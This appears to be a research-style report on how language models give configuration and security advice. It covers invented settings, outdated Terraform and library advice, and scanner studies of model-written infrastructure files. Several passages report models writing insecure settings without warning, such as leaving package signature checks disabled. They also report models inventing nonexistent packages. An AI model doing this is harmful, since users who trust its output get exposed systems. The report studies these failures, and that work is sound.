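The argument applies better to arbitrary details than to names. A model would have no pattern from which to infer that `ocredit` needs a negative number to require a minimum, or that `difok` defaults to 1. Real training text also contains mistakes and instructions for several versions of the same tool, and Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text to push models' error rates above the bounds they derived.

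Their first inequality holds even if the facts are not random, so it could apply to configuration keys of any kind. To use it, someone would have to measure how often a model mistakes invented keys for real ones and real keys for invented ones, and nobody seems to have done so.

The argument about grading carries over more easily, because it depends on how answers are scored and not on the kind of fact involved. For example, the accuracy score used by Vaidya and colleagues ignores invented keys, so a model that adds a doubtful key can gain if the key is real and loses nothing if it doesn't exist. But that score was for research, and there is no evidence that any developer trains models on it.

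### Has newer training changed this?

Newer models may invent answers less often. Among the 17 models that Dasu and colleagues tested, the two from 2023 invented answers to 66% and 90% of the impossible requests, while the five from 2026 did so 23% to 51% of the time. However, the 2023 models were also much smaller. Among models with 30 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder from 2024 invented answers to 37% of the requests, which is between the rates for two 2026 models, Gemma 4 (29%) and Granite 4.1 (40%).

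The gains are also uneven. The rate of invention on requests that are impossible in theory fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest, a much bigger drop than for plausible names. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, accepted all 22 of the fictional JavaScript and Rust packages. MiniMax-M3 did best but still accepted half.

When better models invented something, they more often warned that it might not exist but wrote the code anyway. This happened in 29% of the inventions from the three models that invented least, compared with 4% for CodeLlama and CodeGemma, the two that invented most. These shares are rough because the automatic grader agreed with human labels on this point only 67% of the time. Dasu and colleagues interpret the pattern as models learning to notice a problem before they learn to act on it.

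Newer models do not always abstain more often. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, two versions of GPT-5 from August and October 2025 gave wrong answers to 49% and 52% of SimpleQA questions and left only about 5% unanswered. There seem to be no published figures on how often the strongest models of December 2026 decline to name a setting.

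## How much of the advice is out of date?

Nobody seems to have measured how often language models recommend outdated security settings. The closest evidence concerns programming libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. In the largest study, models listed the inputs of functions that had changed over time, and about 4% to 14% of the inputs they listed belonged to a different version, depending on the model and the library.

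### Why a model gives the old setting

A training cutoff explains only some outdated advice, because a model can give an old setting even when its training data includes the new one. Suppose a tool's developers renamed a setting last spring after ten years under the old name. The training data may include thousands of tutorials, forum answers and configuration files with the old name, and only a few dozen with the new one. A model that writes whatever is likely will tend to use the old name.

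The old name also stays correct for some users. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) collected about 70,000 files in which Python projects list the libraries they need. Many projects had locked a library to a version well behind the latest, sometimes by several years. Training data therefore mixes code for many versions, and standard training does not sort it by version.

A chatbot sees only the question, so it often doesn't know which version of the software the user has. The newest advice can therefore be as wrong for that user as the oldest. For example, advice to put `enforce_for_root` in pwquality.conf applies only to versions of Red Hat Enterprise Linux later than 8.3.

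### What models know about versions

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, led by Chong Wang, that found calls to deprecated functions at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. Developers advise against using deprecated functions and often plan to remove them. The study tested code completion, in which a model continues code that someone has started, and the models it tested are now old.

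LibEvoBench, published in June 2026, is newer and much larger. It covers 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, which are Python libraries for machine learning and scientific computing. Cipollone and colleagues installed each version, compared it with the official documentation, and recorded its functions and their parameters. A parameter, which is a named input to a function, is the closest thing in a library to a setting.

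The test has about 124,000 questions, divided among three tasks:

- API Calling: fill in a missing function call in real code from GitHub.
- API Identification: name a function from a description that leaves out its name.
- Signature Recall: list all the parameters of a named function in a stated version, from memory.

Some questions were about stable functions, which are the same in every version covered. The rest were about functions that the developers had added, removed or changed. All 13 models did worse on the changed functions:

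| Model | Stable functions | Changed functions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 52.6 |

The overall scores of the other six models fell between 60.3 and 77.6. The formula for the overall score is

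2SE/(S + E) − 0.5 × σ − 0.5 × A

where S and E are the scores on stable and changed functions, σ measures how much E varies between versions, and A is the share of answers that belong to the wrong version. For GPT-5.4, the first term is about 89.1 and the two penalties are 2.0 and 1.0, which gives 86.1. The published figure differs slightly because Cipollone and colleagues apply the formula to each library and task before averaging.

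The gap between scores on stable and changed functions was small for the oldest library versions and grew with newer ones. On PyTorch, it rose from 5.6 to 11.5 points for Sonnet 4.6 and from 7.5 to 24.8 points for GPT-5.1. Letting these models reason before answering improved their scores, but the gap still widened at about the same rate.

Cutoffs alone can't explain this. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern, even though their cutoffs are later than every version in the test. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much code people had written for each version by the time the models were trained. They did not count that code, but their explanation fits the finding by Jain and colleagues that models make more mistakes with rarely used functions. Cutoffs still matter. Among models whose cutoff fell within the range of versions tested, scores on changed functions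 dropped by 4.8 points across the versions before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it.

In the API Calling task, Cipollone and colleagues found that stating the exact library version made no measurable difference in any model family. They had first added a description of the function they wanted, which raised scores by 10 to 20 points. With reasoning turned on, stating the version raised scores on changed PyTorch functions by 1.7 to 2.8 points.

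This finding covers only a task in which the model had to choose the right function. Answers from the wrong version were rare, usually about 1% or less, so stating the version could correct few errors. Most of the mistakes were real functions that did not fit the code, or names that had never existed. Versions mattered more for parameters, but every question about parameters stated the version, so the study can't show whether stating it helped.

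The parameter results are the most relevant to settings. In the Signature Recall task, 4.0% to 6.3% of the parameters that GPT-5.5 listed for changed functions came from the wrong version, depending on the library. For Qwen3.5 35B, the range was 8.6% to 13.9%. Some of these parameters were too new rather than outdated. Parameters that appeared in no version were at least as common, at 6.1% to 16.2% for GPT-5.5. Some of those may still work, because certain functions accept parameters that aren't listed in their signatures.

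When the models wrote a function call instead of listing every parameter, only 0.6% to 2.6% of the parameters they used came from the wrong version. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that models write only the parameters they are most confident about. Such omissions are a problem in a security configuration, because any setting left out keeps its default.

Cipollone and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 web search for 16,444 PyTorch tasks, each of which stated the version, but it never ran a search. A model may not look anything up if it doesn't detect a gap in its knowledge.

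### When the new documentation is in the prompt

In an April 2026 study, Ashik and colleagues tested what happens when a developer supplies the missing information. They collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023 and asked 11 models with earlier cutoffs to write code using each changed function. The prompt contained a short notice of the change, either alone or with the function's full documentation.

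| | Notice only | Notice and documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that used the change, at least in part | 74.64% | 92.87% |
| Share of that code that ran | 42.55% | 66.36% |

Models therefore usually followed the supplied text, but their code often didn't work. The published figures imply that about 34% of all answers both used the change and ran when the model had only the notice, and about 58% did when it also had the documentation.

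Changes to existing functions, such as a different parameter under the same function name, were the hardest. Even with the documentation, only 58.19% of the code that used such a change ran. For GPT-4o mini, adding the documentation lowered this share from 77.69% to 70.16%. These changes resemble a configuration key that keeps its name but needs a different value.

In one case, the prompt described `numpy.unique_values`, a function that NumPy added in 2024. GPT-4o mini called the older `numpy.unique` instead and named the result `unique_values`, so the code looks as if it follows the documentation.

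Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation increased the share of runnable code from 66% to about 74%. All 11 models are old and most are small, so newer ones may follow documentation more closely. Code that runs may still be wrong, and the study did not test whether any of it was secure.

### From libraries to security settings

These studies tested Python libraries, mostly for data science, and none included a firewall rule or a login setting. Advice on security tools should go out of date for the same reasons, because those tools also change between versions and old tutorials for them stay online. The percentages don't carry over, though, because Cipollone and colleagues chose libraries that change quickly, and between 33% and 71% of the functions they tracked had changed. They found the same pattern in the web libraries Django and aiohttp, but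 advice about a tool whose settings rarely change is less likely to be out of date.

Outdated code may fail the first time someone runs it, but it can also keep working for a while. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) tested a call to each of 830 deprecated functions, methods and classes from 33 libraries in successive releases. After the developers had announced the deprecation, 68.6% of the calls still worked, including those that produced a warning. By August 2025, most of the calls had stopped working.

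Developers often keep old names working for a time so that an upgrade doesn't break existing programs, as OpenSSH does with old keywords. A successful test therefore doesn't show that a model's advice is current.

### An S3 bucket in four versions

Amazon S3 stores files in containers called buckets. Its versioning feature keeps earlier copies so that the owner can recover files that someone overwrites or deletes. Terraform manages buckets through a plugin called the AWS provider, which has its own version number.

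With version 3 of the provider, users turned on versioning inside the block that describes the bucket. HashiCorp's *Manage Terraform provider upgrades*, from the company that makes Terraform, has an example for version 3.74.3 that works like this:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "backups" {
  bucket = "example-backups"
  versioning {
    enabled = true
  }
}
```

Version 4.0 came out in February 2022 and moved versioning, encryption and several other features into separate blocks, which Terraform calls resources. HashiCorp announced the change in *Terraform AWS Provider 4.0 Refactors S3 Bucket Resource*. The same bucket now looks like this:

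```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "backups" {
  bucket = "example-backups"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_versioning" "backups" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.backups.id
  versioning_configuration {
    status = "Enabled"
  }
}
```

A model that has learned from years of version 3 files can easily write the first form for a user who needs the second. Version mismatches also turn up in the Text-to-Terraform benchmark, but no study seems to have counted how often models still write the old S3 form. The effect on the user depends on the exact release, according to OpenFabr's *Terraform AWS Provider Version 4 Upgrade Guide*, a copy of HashiCorp's guide:

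| Provider version | Result of the old form |
|---|---|
| 3.x | It works. |
| 4.0 to 4.8 | Terraform reports "Value for unconfigurable attribute". |
| 4.9 and later 4.x | It works, with a deprecation notice. |
| 5.0 | HashiCorp planned to remove the old form. |

The last row is only a plan, so a user of version 5.0 or later should check the documentation for that release.

The error in versions 4.0 to 4.8 is easy to notice, but an agent could fix it badly by deleting the `versioning` block. The guide allows this for an existing bucket, which keeps its current setting. A new bucket would have no versioning, and Terraform would no longer report a problem.

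From version 4.9, if a user of the old form entirely deletes a setting from the bucket block, Terraform doesn't detect the difference and reports "No changes". This applies to `policy` and `grant`, which control who can access the bucket, as well as to versioning and encryption. If a model advised a user to delete a policy that makes a bucket public, the file would look safe, but the bucket would stay public.

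Advice can also be too new for the user's version of the Terraform provider. In the forum thread *Terraform "ping-pongs" encryption config for S3 buckets*, a user describes Terraform switching a bucket's encryption setting back and forth. The user had combined the new encryption resource with version 3 of the provider, and was surprised that it had worked at all.

Both forms remain in public code. In March 2022, a US Census Bureau developer rewrote one of the bureau's Terraform modules for version 4 of the provider (badra001, 2022, *re-factor s3 changes for v4 provider*). The module's earlier releases use the old form. A model trained on the module's whole history would see both, with little to show which one a particular user needs.

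Even a correct update can limit which security problems a scanner finds. Snyk's scanner documentation, *Terraform AWS Provider support*, warns that this can happen when users move S3 settings into separate resources, depending on how they do it.

Defaults also change, so whether a setting can safely be left out depends on the version. According to Scalr's *AWS Provider v6.0*, version 6.0, released in June 2025, reversed two defaults for Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse. New databases are now encrypted and closed to the public unless the user chooses otherwise. A model that learned the new defaults could call both settings unnecessary, which is correct for version 6.0 but would expose a user still on version 5.

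Amazon also changes S3 itself, whatever version of Terraform the user has. Pulumi's *BucketServerSideEncryptionConfiguration* (2025), the documentation for a similar tool, notes that a bucket goes back to Amazon's default encryption when a user removes the separate encryption resource. A missing encryption setting is therefore less serious than it would be without this default. The same page announced that from March 2026, S3 would block encryption with customer-supplied keys on all new buckets. Older instructions for using such keys would then fail on a new bucket unless the user first lifted the block.

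### Settings that last less than a year

Some settings now expire faster than developers release new language models. An application that uses a language model has a setting that names the model, such as `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`. When the provider retires the model, requests that use that name fail. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites trackers that put the typical life of a commercial model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. Providers give between two weeks and a year of notice.

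Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out in 2026 with a training data cutoff of August 2025. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-August 2025 and shut it down on October 28, after 76 days' notice. Sonnet 4.6's training data could therefore include at most a few weeks of text about the retirement, compared with all the earlier code that used the old model's name. As a result, an agent that relies on Sonnet 4.6's memory could set up an application to use a model that was shut down before Sonnet 4.6 was available.

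People are slow to update these names too. Kim searched GitHub for changes where developers replaced models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date, and the median was 39 days late. Reviewers classed only 40% of the late replacements as repairs to a live system, so not all of those applications had broken. Longer notice seems to help. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of replacements were late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. Replacing the API required rewriting code rather than changing a name, which may also have led developers to plan ahead.

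Correcting the model name is sometimes not enough, because the new model may reject other settings that the old one accepted, such as `max_tokens`, which limits the length of a reply. In about 8% of the replacements that reviewers confirmed, the application had hidden the error from its users, as with a program for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

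## When the settings are valid, are they secure?

Valid settings are often insecure, but how often depends on what the user asked for and what counts as insecure. In the largest comparison with human work, from August 2026, model-written infrastructure files received 3.2 to 3.9 times as many security warnings per resource as human-written files of similar size. But more than half of the requests in that test asked for something insecure, and some of the warnings concern features that do little to keep attackers out.

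An insecure setting is easy to miss because it doesn't cause an error. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to repair a Terraform file for virtual servers with unencrypted disks. The model changed `associate_public_ip_address` from true to false, which is valid and looks like an improvement, but it left the disks unencrypted.

Researchers usually look for insecure settings with a *scanner*, a program that compares configuration files with a list of security rules. Checkov, Trivy and KICS are widely used examples. The scanner reports each broken rule as a "finding".

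### Model-written and human-written files

Scanners also find plenty of problems in files that people wrote, so a count of findings in model-written files means little without a comparison. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran the scanners Checkov, Trivy and KICS on both model-written and human-written files. The model-written files came from GenIaC-SecBench, a benchmark of 100 deployment tasks. Sixty were simple, such as setting up one storage bucket, and 40 combined several parts, such as networks, access controls and logging.

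Shaw tested 12 configurations of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three small open models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 were each tested in more than one reasoning mode. The standing instructions asked for production-ready files and did not mention security. The models completed 1,196 of 1,200 files. For comparison, Shaw took 634 human-written templates from three public collections.

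The main measure was

findings per resource = (Checkov + Trivy + KICS findings) / resources in the file

A simple total would reward a model for writing less. Microsoft's Phi-3 had the fewest findings because it wrote almost no usable infrastructure.

Findings per resource fall as files get longer, so dividing by the number of resources doesn't fully correct for file length. The human-written files with one resource averaged 4.51 findings per resource, and those with twenty or more averaged 1.10. One likely reason is that long files contain many small resources that few rules cover, such as the separate versioning resource for a bucket.

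The models' files had about 3 resources for simple tasks and 50 for complex ones, while the human files averaged 5.31. A comparison that ignored file size could therefore favour either the models or the humans. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 12.12 findings per resource on simple tasks, above the human average of 2.66. On complex tasks its median was 0.68, below the human median of 1.00.

Shaw therefore compared files only with others of similar size:

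| Resources in the file | Models' findings per resource, as a multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3–5 | 2.3 |
| 6–10 | 1.8 |
| 11–20 | 2.3 |
| 20+ | 1.4 (not statistically significant) |

The gap is much smaller in the largest files than in the smallest, although it does not shrink with every increase in size. Across all sizes, the rate for each of the 12 configurations was between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human rate, so switching between these models would have made little difference. Shaw points out that short files probably also get the least review, since a five-line bucket definition looks obviously correct.

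Reasoning helped a little. With Anthropic's extended thinking turned on, Claude Opus 4.6 had 13.2% fewer findings per resource on simple tasks. An instruction to think step by step made no measurable difference.

The human templates are an imperfect comparison because they weren't written for Shaw's 100 tasks, and many are teaching examples, which may be deliberately minimal. Shaw doesn't know whether this makes the human rate too high or too low.

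A counting problem probably exaggerates the gap for the smallest files. Shaw's program found an average of only 0.90 resources in the models' files for CloudFormation, Amazon's infrastructure format, and 1.15 in those for Kubernetes. Shaw considers both counts too low. When the program misses resources in a file, it groups that file with smaller ones and overstates its findings per resource. These two formats make up 240 of the 1,196 files. The counts for Terraform are more reliable, but Shaw leaves a fair comparison by format to later work.

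Many of the files would also have failed before exposing anything. Only 27% to 35% of the files from the leading models passed a check for valid structure. Models with higher pass rates did not have noticeably more or fewer findings per resource.

### What the prompts asked for

Shaw classified 52 of the 100 prompts as asking for an insecure state. One requested a virtual server "with a public IP and open SSH port", so a model gets a finding for doing what the user asked. Another 33 prompts asked for protection, such as a private bucket. Only the remaining 15, which described a function without mentioning security either way, test what a model does by default.

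The first version of Shaw's paper wrongly described all the prompts as functional. Chauhan found the mistake while auditing the published data and sorted the prompts independently. Shaw reports both classifications:

| What the prompt asked for | Prompts (Shaw) | Multiple of human rate (Shaw) | Prompts (Chauhan) | Multiple of human rate (Chauhan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insecure state | 52 | 3.72 | 49 | 3.73 |
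| A protective state | 33 | 2.39 | 41 | 3.38 |
| A function only | 15 | 4.01 | 10 | 2.50 |

Shaw's and Chauhan's classifications match on 75 of the 100 prompts. Most of the disagreements concern complex tasks with mixed requirements, such as private connections behind a public-facing load balancer. The choice of classification reverses the result for default behaviour. Relative to people, models do worst on prompts that don't mention security under Shaw's classification, but best on them under Chauhan's. Shaw concludes that the benchmark can't measure default behaviour.

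The overall gap remains when the insecure requests are excluded. The 12 configurations' rates were then 2.40 to 3.87 times the human rate under Shaw's classification and 2.48 to 4.21 times under Chauhan's.

### When nobody mentions security

In another study from August 2026, *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues tested defaults directly, though on only one task. They asked 16 models, without mentioning security, for an Ansible "role" to install the web server Tomcat 10. Ansible is a tool that configures servers from files, and a role is a reusable set of those files. They compared the results with 119 roles that people had shared on Ansible Galaxy, a public library.

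The 135 Ansible roles averaged 0.634 on a security scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity's Sonar was the only model that scored above that average, with 0.669. No model used Ansible Vault, Ansible's feature for encrypting passwords, and six models did not set file permissions.

Konala and colleagues conclude that the models consistently did worse than people, but the difference is small: their figures imply an average of about 0.60 for the models and 0.64 for the roles written by people. They scored the roles with their own quality framework, and each model wrote only one role. The models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, were also at least a year old by then.

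The newest models with comparable results are Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had them build web applications from 100 specifications through two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each agent built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once with an extra paragraph of security requirements. Andročec checked the resulting 400 applications with a fixed set of scanners.

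With the extra paragraph, the average number of findings per application fell from about 20 for both agents to 13.2 for Claude Code and 13.8 for Codex. Most of the improvement came from settings, such as security headers, cookie attributes and how much error pages reveal. One instruction in the paragraph was to set the cookie attribute HttpOnly, which stops scripts on a page from reading a login cookie. Both agents could evidently configure these protections but often left them out unless asked.

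The extra paragraph roughly doubled the number of packages that the applications listed, from about 3 to more than 6. Some of the new packages handled logins for applications that had no users. Serious findings in the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54, but serious known vulnerabilities in the packages rose from 198 to 344.

Many of these vulnerabilities came from the choice of package. The security paragraph required a strong method of storing passwords, such as bcrypt, and many applications used the bcrypt package, which brings in vulnerable build tools. The package bcryptjs does the same job without them. Among the Node.js applications with the security paragraph, 12 used only alternatives of this kind, and none had a serious package vulnerability. The 67 that used at least one package like bcrypt averaged 5.1. Andročec noticed this pattern after the experiment and did not assign the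 packages at random, so it needs to be tested in a later experiment.

Andročec did not include human-written applications, so the study can't show whether the newer models have closed the gap that Shaw found. Shaw's data show some sign of progress. On simple tasks, GPT-4o had a median of 6.88 findings per resource and GPT-5 had a median of 3.25. No one seems to have published scanner results for the strongest models of December 2026.

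### When the user asks for security

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, varied how much the prompt said about security. They gave seven models 17 tasks involving Amazon storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks. Each task had three levels of instruction:

- Level 1 did not mention security.
- Level 2 gave general advice, such as to encrypt data and block public access.
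- Level 3 listed the scanner rules by number, along with the settings that each one required.

Each model wrote 510 files, 170 per level. Vargas and colleagues checked each file with Terraform's `validate` command, then ran Checkov and Trivy on those that passed. A file passed Checkov only if it broke no rules, and passed Trivy only if it had no findings of medium severity or above.

| Model | Valid files | Trivy passes at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Checkov passes at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Files scanned at level 3 |
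|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.4% | 4, 105, 124 | 0, 4, 31 | 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 5, 78, 84 | 0, 0, 2 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 2, 51, 24 | 0, 0, 2 | 146 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 121 |

The paper calls the Claude model "Claude Opus 4" but lists its identifier as `claude-opus-4-5`, which is Claude Opus 4.5. The other three models, all small and open, did about as badly on security as WizardCoder and wrote far fewer valid files.

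Validity was a poor guide to security. WizardCoder's files were valid almost as often as Gemini's, but only one of the 121 scanned at level 3 passed Trivy. Even the best models' files almost never passed either scanner at level 1.

The level 2 results are the most encouraging, because a few general reminders, which a user with little expertise could write, raised Claude's Trivy passes from 4 to 105. The level 3 prompt lists the rules that the scanners then apply, so the model needs less security knowledge of its own. Claude passed Trivy on 92.5% of its level 3 files, which shows that it can follow a detailed checklist, but it passed Checkov on only 23.1%.

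GPT-5.4 passed Trivy less often at level 3 than at level 2. According to Vargas and colleagues, the detailed instructions led it to add encrypted logs, and Trivy could not resolve the references between the log and key resources. Some of GPT-5.4's failures may therefore be due to the scanner's limits.

Konala and colleagues also put rules from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes hardening guides for common software, into a long structured prompt. Only four of the 16 models wrote working code that followed the format. The best, Claude Opus 4, met 95.2% of the Tomcat rules, while Gemini 2.5 Pro met 38.1%. The best human-written role met 23.8%, but the comparison is unfair because the models were given the rules, while the people had probably not written their roles to satisfy them.

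Omissions were already the main problem with earlier models. Debono and Sare (*The Dual-Edged Sword*, 2025) asked chatbots for advice in line with the CIS guides for two database programs, MySQL and MongoDB, and counted how many of the guides' recommendations each answer mentioned. GPT-4 did best, mentioning 31 of 76 recommendations for MySQL and 14 of 23 for MongoDB. Google's Gemini mentioned 11 and 7.

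With up to two follow-up questions, GPT-4's totals rose to 58 and 23. However, these questions contained keywords from the recommendations GPT-4 had missed, such as "wildcard hostnames", so an administrator would have to know what was missing to ask them. Even after the follow-ups, GPT-4's advice matched none of the nine recommendations for MySQL's file permissions.

### When the request is insecure

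Users also ask for insecure settings, sometimes without realising it. Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari tested how GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash respond to such requests in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026). They collected insecure scripts from GitHub for Ansible and Puppet, another tool that configures servers, and used them to write 89 scenarios. Each scenario steered the model towards a weakness without calling it one. For example, a scenario could ask the model to protect passwords with SHA-1, an outdated method.

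| Result | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 7% | 7% |
| Insecure, with a warning | 17% | 37% |
| Insecure, without a warning | 75% | 56% |

Every scenario pushed the model towards an insecure answer, so the 7% measures how often these two models overrode an unsafe instruction, not how often ordinary requests get a secure answer. Whether a model should override such an instruction is debatable, since a user may need an old method to keep an old system running. A warning would serve that user better than a refusal or a silent change, so the most worrying figures are the 75% and 56% of answers that were insecure and had no warning.

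Adding the word "secure" to the request did not help much. The share of secure answers rose to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini, and the share of insecure answers with no warning fell to 44% and 34%.

In one of these requests, the user supplied an Ansible file containing `gpgcheck=0`, which turns off the check that a software package is authentic. The user asked for new, secure code to start two services and refresh the package lists. GPT-4o left the check off and did not mention it. This request is closer to everyday use than a request for SHA-1, because people often paste in an existing file and ask for a change to another part of it.

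### Recognising a weakness and avoiding it

A model can write a setting that it will identify as insecure when asked. In a trial before the main study, Firouzi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for an Ansible file with a built-in administrator password, an unencrypted download and a service open to every network address. The result contained six kinds of weakness and no warning. When they asked about the security of the same file, ChatGPT identified four of the six.

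In a larger test, the researchers gave GPT-4o 341 insecure scripts from GitHub and asked it to analyse their security. It found the weakness in 42% of them. With step-by-step instructions, it found 88% of the weaknesses in the Ansible scripts and 94% in the Puppet scripts. It could therefore detect most of these weaknesses, but its answers to the 89 scenarios rarely reflected that ability. The two tests are not equivalent, though, because finding faults in a script is a narrower task than writing a file that is secure and satisfies the request.

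An experiment on training gives stronger evidence that the two abilities are partly separate. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could point out nine kinds of weakness in existing scripts and in scripts they wrote themselves.

They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported weaknesses that are real) and recall (the share of real weaknesses that the model reports):

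F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When prompted to look for weaknesses while writing scripts, GPT-4 had a precision of 0.525 and a recall of 0.575, which gives an F1 of 0.549. Its F1 was slightly higher, at 0.592, when it was prompted to look for them while inspecting scripts. The models rarely mentioned weaknesses when the prompt only asked for a script.

The researchers then trained CodeLlama-13B, a small open model, on different sets of examples:

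| Training examples | F1 when writing | F1 when inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.303 |
| Inspecting only | 0.244 | 0.850 |
| Writing only | 0.667 | 0.138 |
| Both | 0.771 | 0.858 |

Training CodeLlama on inspection made it much better at finding weaknesses in other people's scripts but did not help it flag weaknesses in its own. So a developer can't assume that a model that reviews configuration files well will also write them well. CodeLlama is an old model, and larger ones may transfer the skill better.

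Even the best F1 score for writing does not measure how often the model avoided a weakness. In one example, the trained model wrote `password: secret` under a comment telling the user to remove hard-coded secrets. Unless the user reads the comment and changes the line, running the file sets up a server with that password.

### How much a scanner count is worth

The argument against using scanner counts to measure security is that many rules have little to do with attacks. In the Terraform study, the two Checkov rules that the models' files broke most often at level 3 concerned Amazon S3 buckets. The first, broken 583 times, requires event notifications, which alert other software when a file in the bucket changes. The second, broken 534 times, requires replication, which copies the bucket's files to another region.

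Replication protects against the loss of a region, and notifications can help a company monitor its data. Neither controls who can read the bucket, and a developer's test bucket may not need either. Because a file fails Checkov if it breaks a single rule, Checkov's pass rates are a poor measure of how exposed the files were. Trivy's pass rates are a better guide because Vargas and colleagues ignored its low-severity findings. Most of Claude's level 3 files passed Trivy but failed Checkov, which Vargas and colleagues think may be acceptable outside live systems.

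Shaw's totals have a similar weakness. They add up the findings from three scanners, so one missing setting can count three times. Trivy and KICS grade their findings by severity. They rated about 18% of those on the models' files high or critical, and half low or informational. Shaw gives no such breakdown for the human templates, so the gap of about 3.5 times might be larger or smaller for serious problems alone.

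The comparison is defensible mainly because the same scanners checked both sets of files, so an overly strict rule raises both counts. This makes the ratio more reliable than either count alone, provided such rules apply about equally to both sets. That condition is difficult to check, because about 70% of the findings on the models' files did not fit any of Shaw's named categories, such as networking or encryption.

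Andročec took more care over duplicates and false alarms, merging findings that several scanners reported and setting aside 832 of the remaining 7,553 as likely false alarms. A common false alarm was for programs that accept connections on every network address, which is normal inside a container (a sealed environment for running one program).

Jha and colleagues also note that scanners look for known patterns, so they can miss a combination of permissions that no rule covers but that lets a user gain more access than intended. The Terraform study scanned only valid files. Models often failed validation on the tasks that combined encryption keys with network logs, so the study did not scan some of the most security-relevant attempts.

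Experts may not agree on the right answer either. Shaw asked three cloud security practitioners to rate how relevant a sample of the tasks was to security. Their agreement was 0.059, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Testing whether an attacker could get in would give better evidence of security than running another scanner. Neither Shaw nor Vargas and colleagues ran such a test, and Andročec did not confirm that any finding was exploitable. A simple count of findings can give equal weight to a login port open to the whole internet and a storage bucket without a second copy, although only the open port lets a stranger try passwords.

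## Do people notice the errors, and has harm followed?

In user studies, people often accept insecure advice from a model, and some apply it even when they doubt it. The studies are small, and none seems to have observed professional administrators configuring a server. Harm in real systems is harder to establish. Scans have found thousands of AI-built applications that let strangers read their databases, but no public incident report seems to include the model's answer that led to the exposure.

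### Programmers and their confidence

The best-known study is now mainly of historical interest because the model it tested is several generations old. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and the other 14 could not. Both groups could search the web.

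The Codex users wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. On the task of signing a message cryptographically, only 3% of them gave a secure answer, compared with 21% of participants without Codex. Codex often used code libraries whose own documentation warned that they were insecure, and many participants accepted its answer without checking further.

Yet on every task, Codex users rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without Codex did. Codex users who trusted it more tended to give less secure answers. On a task about restricting access to files, those who gave insecure answers rated their trust in Codex at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who gave secure answers.

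The evidence on security is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The comparison group had only 14 people, so its 21% figure represents three people. The difference between the groups across all five tasks, after adjusting for experience, fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Other studies differ on whether AI assistants make code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. In one, students using Codex made at most 10% more critical security errors. In the other, GitHub Copilot improved security, but only on harder problems. In the paper's own experiment, 44 professional developers each completed one Java task with Copilot, running GPT-4o, and a different one without it.

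One task was to set up an encrypted connection, which involves choices much like those in a configuration file. The developer has to choose which versions of the encryption protocol to allow and whether to check that the server's name matches its certificate. Nobody added the name check. Eighteen of the 22 Copilot users allowed an outdated protocol version or didn't specify a version, as did 19 of the 22 developers working without Copilot.

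No solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot, and Copilot didn't significantly change the developers' confidence. One of the Copilot users said that their connection was insecure, compared with three of the others. The difference is in the same direction as in the Codex study, but the numbers are too small to confirm or rule out a real effect. The studies show more consistently that people overrate the security of their code, with or without a model. These developers did so even though they knew that the researchers would grade them on security.

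Only two of the developers deliberately raised security in their prompts to Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert, but it still wrote code that accepted any certificate, which would let an attacker impersonate the server. Copilot fixed the problem when the developer asked it to double-check.

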